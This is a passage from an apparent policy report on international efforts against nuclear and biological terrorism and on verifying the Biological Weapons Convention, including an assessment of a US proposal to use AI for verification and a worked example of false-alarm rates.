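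More than 180 of the UN's 193 members have submitted at least one report on what they have done. A committee of the Council reviews the reports with a small group of experts and records which measures each state has in place. The number of recorded measures has risen over the years, but the committee mostly counts legislation. It has no inspectors, so a state with excellent laws could look good in its records even if a laboratory there was left unlocked.

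Biology has been one of the weaker parts of the record, especially in accounting for and securing materials. The resolution asks for "appropriate effective" measures without defining them. Governments can turn to the International Atomic Energy Agency's standards for nuclear material and to the CWC's inspectorate for chemicals, but biology has no comparable body. A laboratory also can't account for bacteria by quantity, as a nuclear plant does for uranium, because a researcher can remove a trace and grow more.

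In November 2022 the Council extended the committee's mandate to November 2032, again by a unanimous vote. Four weeks earlier, it had split over Russia's accusation about the Ukrainian laboratories. Its members could evidently agree about terrorists and biological weapons even while bitterly divided over accusations against states.

### The nuclear terrorism initiatives

Before the big summits, governments had started to take back dangerous material they had exported. In May 2004 the United States and Russia agreed on a plan for more than a dozen countries to return nuclear fuel they had received from Russia, mostly at American expense (Los Angeles Times' *U.S. and Russia Sign Agreement to Counter Nuclear Threat*). All the unused highly enriched fuel was due back by the end of 2005. The shipments did arrive, but they continued for years after that deadline.

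Presidents Bush and Putin announced the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism in July 2006. It began with 13 countries and grew to 89. Its members endorsed principles that were not legally binding and held workshops and exercises on subjects such as detecting smuggled material and working out where it came from. The United States and Russia co-chaired it and continued to do so after 2014, when most of their other nuclear security work had stopped. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 halted its meetings.

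President Obama invited leaders to four Nuclear Security Summits between 2010 and 2016. The communiqués were bland, but the specific national promises that Obama's staff asked each leader to bring were useful, because a leader who had promised something in 2010 had to face the same colleagues in 2012. When several countries made a promise together, people called it a "gift basket." By the White House's count, countries removed or eliminated about 3.8 tons of highly enriched uranium and plutonium between 2009 and 2016, enough for more than 150 bombs.

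China's part in this is the closest thing to a model for the talks this report considers. China had built small research reactors at home and in several other countries, each fuelled by about a kilogram of highly enriched uranium. American and Chinese specialists worked together to redesign them for a safer fuel. China converted one of its own by 2016, and took back the old fuel from Ghana in 2017 and from Nigeria in 2018. The two countries also opened a training centre for nuclear security in Beijing in March 2016. None of this work involved either country's weapons, and it continued while they were quarrelling about the South China Sea.

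Russia announced in late 2014 that it would not attend the 2016 summit. The series ended with that summit, as planned, and the leaders left the remaining work to international agencies. Without another summit to prepare for, governments had less reason to make new commitments.

### The precedents compared

The levels run from 0 (raised and dropped) through 1 (statement), 2 (channel) and 3 (binding duty) to 4 (duty carried out and checked).

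| Precedent | What came of it | Level | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 agreement, with the 1985 understanding | Duty to report unexplained nuclear incidents | 3 | No end date; never tested by a terrorist bomb |
| 1987 centres, terrorism functions | Left out, except for optional messages | 0 | One well-known message in 2001 |
| 1987 centres, launch notices | Duty to notify, carried out routinely | 3 | Still working after 2022 |
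| Nunn-Lugar, weapons | Destruction that American officials checked | 4 | Russia left from 2012 |
| Nunn-Lugar, biology | Sites cleared in Central Asia; civilian projects in Russia | 4 in Central Asia, 2 in Russia | Part of Russia's 2022 accusation |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Declared stockpiles destroyed under inspection | 4 for states, 3 for private persons | In force |
| Resolution 1540 | National laws and controls | 3 | Committee renewed to 2032 |
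| Global Initiative, 2006 | Exercises and workshops | 2 | Halted in 2022 |
| Nuclear Security Summits | Promises, many of them carried out | 4 for material removed, 1 for communiqués | Ended in 2016 |

Some of these ratings are arguable. The launch notices may deserve a 4, because each side can see the other's missile launches by satellite. The summits' 4 applies to uranium transferred under international safeguards, and would be too high for promises about training or better fences.

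Items that depended on the conduct of private groups, or on a duty to control what private people do, got no further than level 3. Every item that reached level 4 concerned material that a state held and agreed to give up, with someone else able to watch it do so.

### Proposals that left little trace

The table makes this kind of diplomacy look more successful than it was. Successful items leave treaties and budgets behind, while a failed one, such as the Soviet suggestion of 1970 about provocative attacks, may leave only a paragraph in a memoir. The reference works have the same bias. Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War* is a useful list, but it includes only proposals that became agreements. Budjeryn, Saradzhyan and Tobey (2017) compiled a timeline of joint American and Russian work in *25 Years of Nuclear Security Cooperation*, and Potter and Bidgood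 (2021) collected cases of cooperation between the two countries in *End of an Era*.

In January 1989, before biological terrorism was a common topic, a group of Soviet and American specialists called for joint exercises and joint efforts to keep chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from terrorists, according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.S., Kremlin Urged to Unite in Terror Fight*. The Soviets had long been concerned about nuclear terrorism, and the Americans about chemical and biological weapons in countries such as Libya. The next large programme was a response to the Soviet collapse two years later and dealt mainly with nuclear weapons. Lavrov's 2016 proposal for a convention on chemical and biological terrorism never became a treaty.

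CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) is more helpful than most studies because it includes failures. One of its cases is the pause in nuclear testing that began in 1958. The pause held for nearly three years, under two American presidents, while the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on how to verify a permanent ban. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. A study that stopped in 1960 would have counted the pause as a success, and anything that Washington and Beijing set up in 2026 could also be judged a success too early.

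Nobody knows how many proposals about non-state actors governments have raised in private and then dropped. If there were one for every row in the table, counting them would cut the share that reached level 3 or 4 by about half. The true number is probably larger, because making a proposal takes a diplomat almost no effort.

### What the successes had that AI and biology lack

Money is the clearest difference. The United States paid for most of Nunn-Lugar and much of the cost of returning fuel to Russia, and the sellers of warhead uranium made a profit. Congress would be very unlikely to approve payments to Chinese AI companies for holding back their models, and Beijing would rather have chips. Money could do more for DNA screening. A fund to help suppliers in poorer countries buy and run screening software would cost little compared with Nunn-Lugar, and neither rival would have to pay the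 other.

The level 4 results also involved things that people could count. An inspector can weigh uranium, seal the container and check the seal on arrival. China could take back the fuel it had supplied to Ghana, but a Chinese developer can't take back an open-weight model, because users keep their copies. Pathogens are nearly as hard to account for, because they grow and many occur in nature. The countable things in this field are orders for DNA, the machines that print it, and perhaps the laboratories that handle the most dangerous organisms. Controls on these resemble the past successes much more than controls on AI models do.

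Recent shocks helped, though less reliably than people tend to assume. The coup of 1991 led to a programme within months. The Tokyo attack led to fast results in Japan but slow ones in Washington. The 1971 agreement came nine years after the Cuban missile crisis, and no new disaster prompted it. AI-assisted hacking has already caused a shock, but AI-enabled biological attacks have not so far. Covid-19 showed that even an enormous shock would not necessarily bring the two governments together.

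The relationship between the powers mattered too, but it did not have to be stable or friendly for cooperation to begin. Nunn-Lugar began when one side had collapsed and badly needed money, and Russia lost interest as it recovered. In 1987 relations were improving but still far from friendly. The form of the cooperation seems to have made more difference. Any cooperation that required Americans to visit Russian sites, or officials to meet in person, ended after 2012, 2014 or 2022. The missile notices continued after all three dates, even when Russia suspended New START in 2023, and the Resolution 1540 committee survived because renewing it took only a vote.

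This is fairly good news for a notification channel between Washington and Beijing, but a channel reserved for AI incidents that threaten national security might go unused for years, and its operators could be out of practice when a real warning came. The 1987 centres stay in practice by sending notices of missile tests and treaty data. The two governments could use their channel for routine notices from the start, such as changes to their rules on AI models or DNA orders, which would reveal very little.

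## Verifying the biological weapons ban, and the proposal to use AI for it

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has had no inspectors for half a century, partly because biological weapons would give them little to weigh or count. One long attempt to add them collapsed in 2001, and a second was still unfinished in December 2026. In September 2025, President Trump told the United Nations that AI could verify compliance with the ban.

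### Why a biological weapon is hard to find

Bacteria multiply, so a government that wants the option of a biological weapon can keep a few vials and an ordinary-looking factory instead of a stockpile that others could find. It can also clean the factory before visitors arrive, as Soviet institutes did in 1991.

Finding a dangerous organism often doesn't prove a violation, because the BWC's ban depends on the organism's intended purpose. Specialists call this rule the "general purpose criterion", according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). An inspector therefore has to judge what a government is planning. A chemical weapons inspector has an easier job, because nerve agents have almost no peaceful use.

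Inspections also put companies at greater risk than in most industries, because a swab taken to check whether a fermenter held anthrax may pick up a microbe that the company spent years engineering to make a drug. Government biodefence laboratories have secrets to protect too, since a study of a country's weak points would help an attacker.

### The expert study and the protocol

In 1991 the BWC's members asked government experts to examine whether there were scientific ways to check compliance. The experts met four times in 1992 and 1993 and examined 21 possible measures. Some could be done from a distance, such as following scientific publications, tracking trade in equipment and studying satellite pictures. Others required visits to inspect sites, interview staff, go through records or take samples. These measures already included much of what people now want AI to do. The experts concluded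 that no single measure would be enough but that several together could help.

A special conference in 1994 set up the Ad Hoc Group, which negotiated from 1995 to 2001. It had separate coordinators for definitions, compliance and the peaceful exchange of technology (BWC Ad Hoc Group, 1997). Governments disagreed even about definitions. Russia wanted lists of agents and threshold quantities, which would have given inspectors something to measure, but Western governments feared that a list would imply that anything missing from it was allowed.

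By spring 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had a draft of about 200 pages. It would have created an international organisation with three main tools:

1. Declarations. Each year members would report their biodefence programmes, their highest-security laboratories, their vaccine factories and some other work with dangerous agents.
2. Visits. Small teams would go to declared sites, many of them picked at random, to see whether the declarations seemed right. The host would have notice and could limit what the visitors saw.
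3. Challenge investigations. A member that suspected a violation could ask for an investigation of a particular site or of an apparent attack, subject to rules that gave the organisation's council a say.

On July 25, 2001, the chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States could not support the draft protocol and that no redrafting would fix it. He gave three main reasons. The protocol would not catch cheats, because a government with a secret programme would not declare it. It would expose the secrets of American companies and biodefence laboratories. It could also weaken export controls, which some developing countries hoped to use the protocol to loosen. The talks stopped within weeks. That December the United States tried to end the negotiating group's mandate, and the BWC's members had to suspend their review conference for a year.

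Supporters of the protocol replied that it was meant to make cheating harder, not to catch every cheat. A violator would have to submit false declarations every year and keep cover stories ready for visiting inspectors. Supporters also pointed out that inspectors had been visiting chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997 without ruining the industry. Some of the weaknesses the United States criticized existed because its own negotiators had asked for limits on visits.

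The American objections are consistent, since inspections can expose confidential information and still find little, although stronger inspections would both catch more and expose more. But the United States compared the protocol with reliable detection, which was not available, when the real alternative was no checking at all. The trilateral visits of the 1990s give some support to both sides, because the visitors found signs of weapons work, but a defector had told them where to start.

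### What the working group has agreed since 2022

The members put verification back on their agenda in December 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. The group had 60 days of meetings over four years to cover seven subjects, and it missed its deadline of the end of 2025. Guthrie (2025), who reports daily on the meetings, describes how the December session ended without a final report. The annual meeting of members that followed lasted one day because Russia blocked its agenda.

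On verification, the delegates agree only that there should be another working group. The October 2025 draft from the BWC Working Group would have this group consider compulsory declarations, on-site and remote checks, investigations of suspected violations, and perhaps a permanent organisation. Members could also volunteer for trial inspections with companies. Nearly all of this was in the 2001 protocol, but the trials are a good idea because they would show what a visit costs a company and what inspectors find.

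The delegates disagree about what the new group should aim for. Some insist that verification must be legally binding to work, while others would mix binding and voluntary measures. In February 2026 the United States proposed limiting verification to Articles I and II of the treaty, which ban the weapons and require members to destroy any they have. CBW Events reported that many delegations wanted a wider scope, some because they also want the treaty's promises about sharing technology verified.

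The August 2026 session appeared more successful. By its end, delegates had accepted 93.5 percent of the draft, including passages agreed only informally, according to CBW Events. But every acceptance lapses if the whole document fails. The remaining passages were the hardest, and concerned trade sanctions and export controls, how far every decision needs consensus, and what the annual meeting may decide by itself. The export dispute is much the same as in 2001. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes it as one between states that want access to materials and technology and states that want to keep the right to refuse.

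Most delegations broadly supported the draft. Russia and Iran had raised objections in recent sessions, and the United States held out on several points, including a reference to voluntary Chinese-backed guidelines for scientists. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that "the whole process risks imploding" without agreement in December.

The last session opened in Geneva on December 7, 2026, and was due to end on December 11. Secretary-General António Guterres told the delegates in a video message that AI and biotechnology were making the means to develop biological weapons easier to get, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). The annual meeting, planned for December 14 to 16, was to set the dates of the Tenth Review Conference in 2027.

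Even if the Geneva talks succeed, verification would still be a long way off. The 2027 conference would have to approve the new group, and under the 2025 draft the group would report to the Eleventh Review Conference, expected in 2032. The chairman, Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer of Brazil, has looked for parts of the package that could start in 2027.

Some delegates have wondered about working through the Geneva Protocol's older ban on use if the talks fail. The Secretary-General can already investigate alleged use at a member state's request, without the Security Council's permission. This is the closest thing to an inspectorate for biological weapons, although it covers attacks and not secret stockpiles. In October 2026, Russia and 17 other countries asked Guterres to review the mechanism, according to Sputnik's *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism*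 (2026). A review could strengthen or weaken it, depending on who rewrites the rules.

### The American proposal for AI verification

Trump spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on September 23, 2025, promising an AI system to verify the BWC. In the same passage he blamed the Covid-19 pandemic on "reckless experiments overseas", The Washington Times (2025) reported. The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI.

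The two statements are compatible, since a government can offer other countries a tool without letting them regulate the industry that made it. But Trump had promised a system "that everyone can trust", and other countries would be unlikely to trust one without some say in how it worked.

The United States published nothing further about the plan until December 15, when American officials held a lunchtime event alongside the BWC meeting in Geneva. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, listed uses for AI such as helping governments fill in their annual declarations, flagging worrying research, monitoring supply chains, tracing the source of an attack and screening DNA orders. He mentioned verification in the last paragraph of his remarks and did not connect it with AI.

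Jean Pascal Zanders, who has attended BWC meetings for 29 years, was there and judged the proposal insubstantial in his article for The Trench, *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026). He argues that a serious proposal would have come with a concept note, a fact sheet or a working paper for the negotiators, and this one had none. When someone from a non-governmental organisation asked how anyone would establish that an AI system was good enough for verification, the speakers avoided the question. Zanders doubts that Trump had a definite system in mind. He also repeats a Geneva rumour that Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, got the passage into the speech late.

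Lucas Fluegel of the Carnegie Endowment accepted that AI alone would not solve verification, but he thought that experts who criticized the idea had overlooked its political significance. American officials had been lukewarm about verifying the BWC for two decades, and now President Trump had publicly called for it. Fluegel advised diplomats to treat the remark as a political signal and to offer Trump something he would like, such as a way to export American AI. Poorer countries could use the software for medical research and for their declarations, and the treaty would gain a powerful sponsor.

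Events since then favour Zanders. When the August 2026 session opened, the only working paper any government had submitted was Iran's, on attacks on medical and biological facilities. The Americans spent part of the session questioning the words "legally-binding". They accepted a new group on verification, which is some support for Fluegel, but the members had already reopened the subject in 2022. The AI proposal is at level 1, a political statement, on the five-level scale of outcomes.

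### What AI could do for inspectors

In 1993, experts had sensible ideas for monitoring compliance with the biological weapons ban from a distance, but there was nobody to read all the material. AI could help a lot with that reading.

UN inspectors have used trade data to expose a secret biological weapons programme. After the 1991 Gulf War, they found that Iraq had imported far more growth medium, the nutrient that laboratories feed to bacteria, than its hospitals could have used. Iraq could not explain the difference, and in 1995 it admitted that it had produced biological weapons. An AI system could compare customs and company records from many countries to look for similar gaps. These would be harder to detect in a country with a large drug industry, where the same purchases would not stand out from ordinary ones.

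When scientists stop publishing on a subject, it can be a sign that their research has become secret. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals no longer carried papers on nuclear fission, and guessed correctly that the work had become secret. A language model could look for similar gaps across thousands of laboratories and in every major language. Most of the gaps would mean only that a grant had ended or someone had retired. Satellite images could show new buildings, fences and guards, but these are also ambiguous.

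AI could check the members' annual declarations against other sources, such as scientific publications, which hardly anyone does now. Software could flag a laboratory that had been dropped from a country's list while its staff were still publishing from the same address, and diplomats could then ask about it. This is probably the most practical use, since the declarations already exist and a mistake would lead only to an unnecessary question.

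In an outbreak, AI could help investigators compare the organism's genes with known strains, look for signs of engineering, and match the places where people fell ill with wind and travel records. Faster analysis would have done little to shorten the 15-year delay over Sverdlovsk, though, because the Soviet government caused most of it by keeping foreigners out and seizing the hospital records.

### Why most of the alarms would be false

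Even a very accurate AI system would flag mostly innocent laboratories, because violators are rare.

Suppose there are 10,000 biological facilities in the world, and 5 of them secretly work on weapons. An AI system flags 95 percent of the violators and wrongly flags 2 percent of the innocent facilities.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violators | 4.75 | 0.25 | 5 |
| Innocent | 199.9 | 9,795.1 | 9,995 |
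| All | 204.65 | 9,795.35 | 10,000 |

On average, the system produces 199.9 false alarms and 4.75 true ones, so the chance that a flagged facility is a violator is 4.75 ÷ 204.65, or about 2.3 percent. For a flag to be right half the time, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 2 percent to about 0.05 percent.

The system would still be useful for deciding where to look. It narrows 10,000 facilities to about 205 and raises the chance that any one of them is a violator from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 43. Suppose inspectors then visit all 205, and a visit exposes 90 percent of violators and wrongly implicates 5 percent of innocent facilities. About 14 facilities would remain under suspicion, and 4 of them would probably be guilty, which is enough to justify a much closer look. But the calculation assumes that the visits and the software make unrelated mistakes, and a violator who can evade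 one may well be able to evade the other.

It also assumes that governments would accept 200 unjustified visits, although Pfizer would barely accept one. A guilty government could always claim that a visit was due to another false alarm, and with so many false alarms the claim would sound quite plausible.

The 95 percent detection rate is the most doubtful figure. To measure it, engineers need many known violators to test the system on, but only a handful of state programmes are known, most of them decades old. The system would also miss any site not on its list of facilities.

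### What software cannot settle

Under the general purpose criterion, whether work violates the treaty depends on its intent, which may leave no trace in the data. Two laboratories could buy the same equipment, publish similar papers and grow the same bacteria, one for a vaccine and the other for a weapon. A model might detect that one of them reports to a defence ministry, but so do many lawful biodefence laboratories.

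Software also cannot replace access to sites. An AI system might have helped the experts who visited the Soviet institutes in 1991 recognize that the rooms closed for a supposed quarantine mattered, but it could not have gotten them inside. If a government refuses entry, the other members have little more than a suspicion.

The hardest problem is deciding who builds the model. If an American system flagged a Russian institute, the United States might not be able to explain why without revealing intelligence used to build the system. Publishing the whole model would let any government test its own records and adjust them until they were no longer flagged. If the United States published nothing, other countries would have only its word for the accusation. A Russian or Chinese system would raise the same problems for the United States.

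The organisation that monitors nuclear tests offers a possible way around part of this. Its stations record tremors all over the world and send the data to every member, and each government draws its own conclusions. BWC members could likewise pool declarations and trade figures and let each country run its own model on them. They would still disagree, but they would be using the same data. However, most of the data about a laboratory comes from the government that runs it, whereas stations can detect the tremors from a nuclear test even if the government doesn't admit to it.

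### Why checking states would miss a small cell

Nearly all of these methods rely on the traces an institution leaves, and a state programme needs buildings, budgets, staff and years of purchases. Three people working in a rented room file no declaration, publish nothing and look like any other tenants in satellite images. They may also buy too little to show up in trade statistics. A large group such as Aum Shinrikyo, which owned land and companies, might be detected, but the Japanese police would still have to search its premises.

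False alarms would also be a bigger problem in screening individuals than in screening institutes. If the same AI system, with the same accuracy, examined a million people with laboratory training, 5 of whom were planning an attack, it would raise about 20,000 false alarms. Only about one in 4,200 of the people flagged would be planning an attack. The real accuracy would surely be lower, because a person leaves fewer records than an institute. No international body could investigate that many people, and few governments would allow it to try.

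Article IV of the treaty leaves each state to control private persons through its own laws and police. The working group's 2025 draft therefore has a separate section on national laws, which encourages members to update them and to involve private laboratories. If the American proposal to limit verification to Articles I and II succeeded, nobody would verify whether states carry out Article IV. An international body could fairly easily check that a country has the right laws and licenses its laboratories, as the committee on Resolution 1540 already does by reviewing documents, but it could not find a terrorist cell.

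Finding a non-state group's weapons work depends on other tools, such as DNA suppliers that screen their orders, AI companies that notice suspicious requests, and police who can act on a tip. DiNanno listed some of these in Geneva, at an event with verification in its title. Governments have good reason to keep detecting such groups separate from verifying that states comply with the ban, because a state could otherwise point to its strict DNA screening when others asked to see its military laboratories. The main exception is investigating outbreaks, since doctors and geneticists would begin in much the same way whoever had released the disease.
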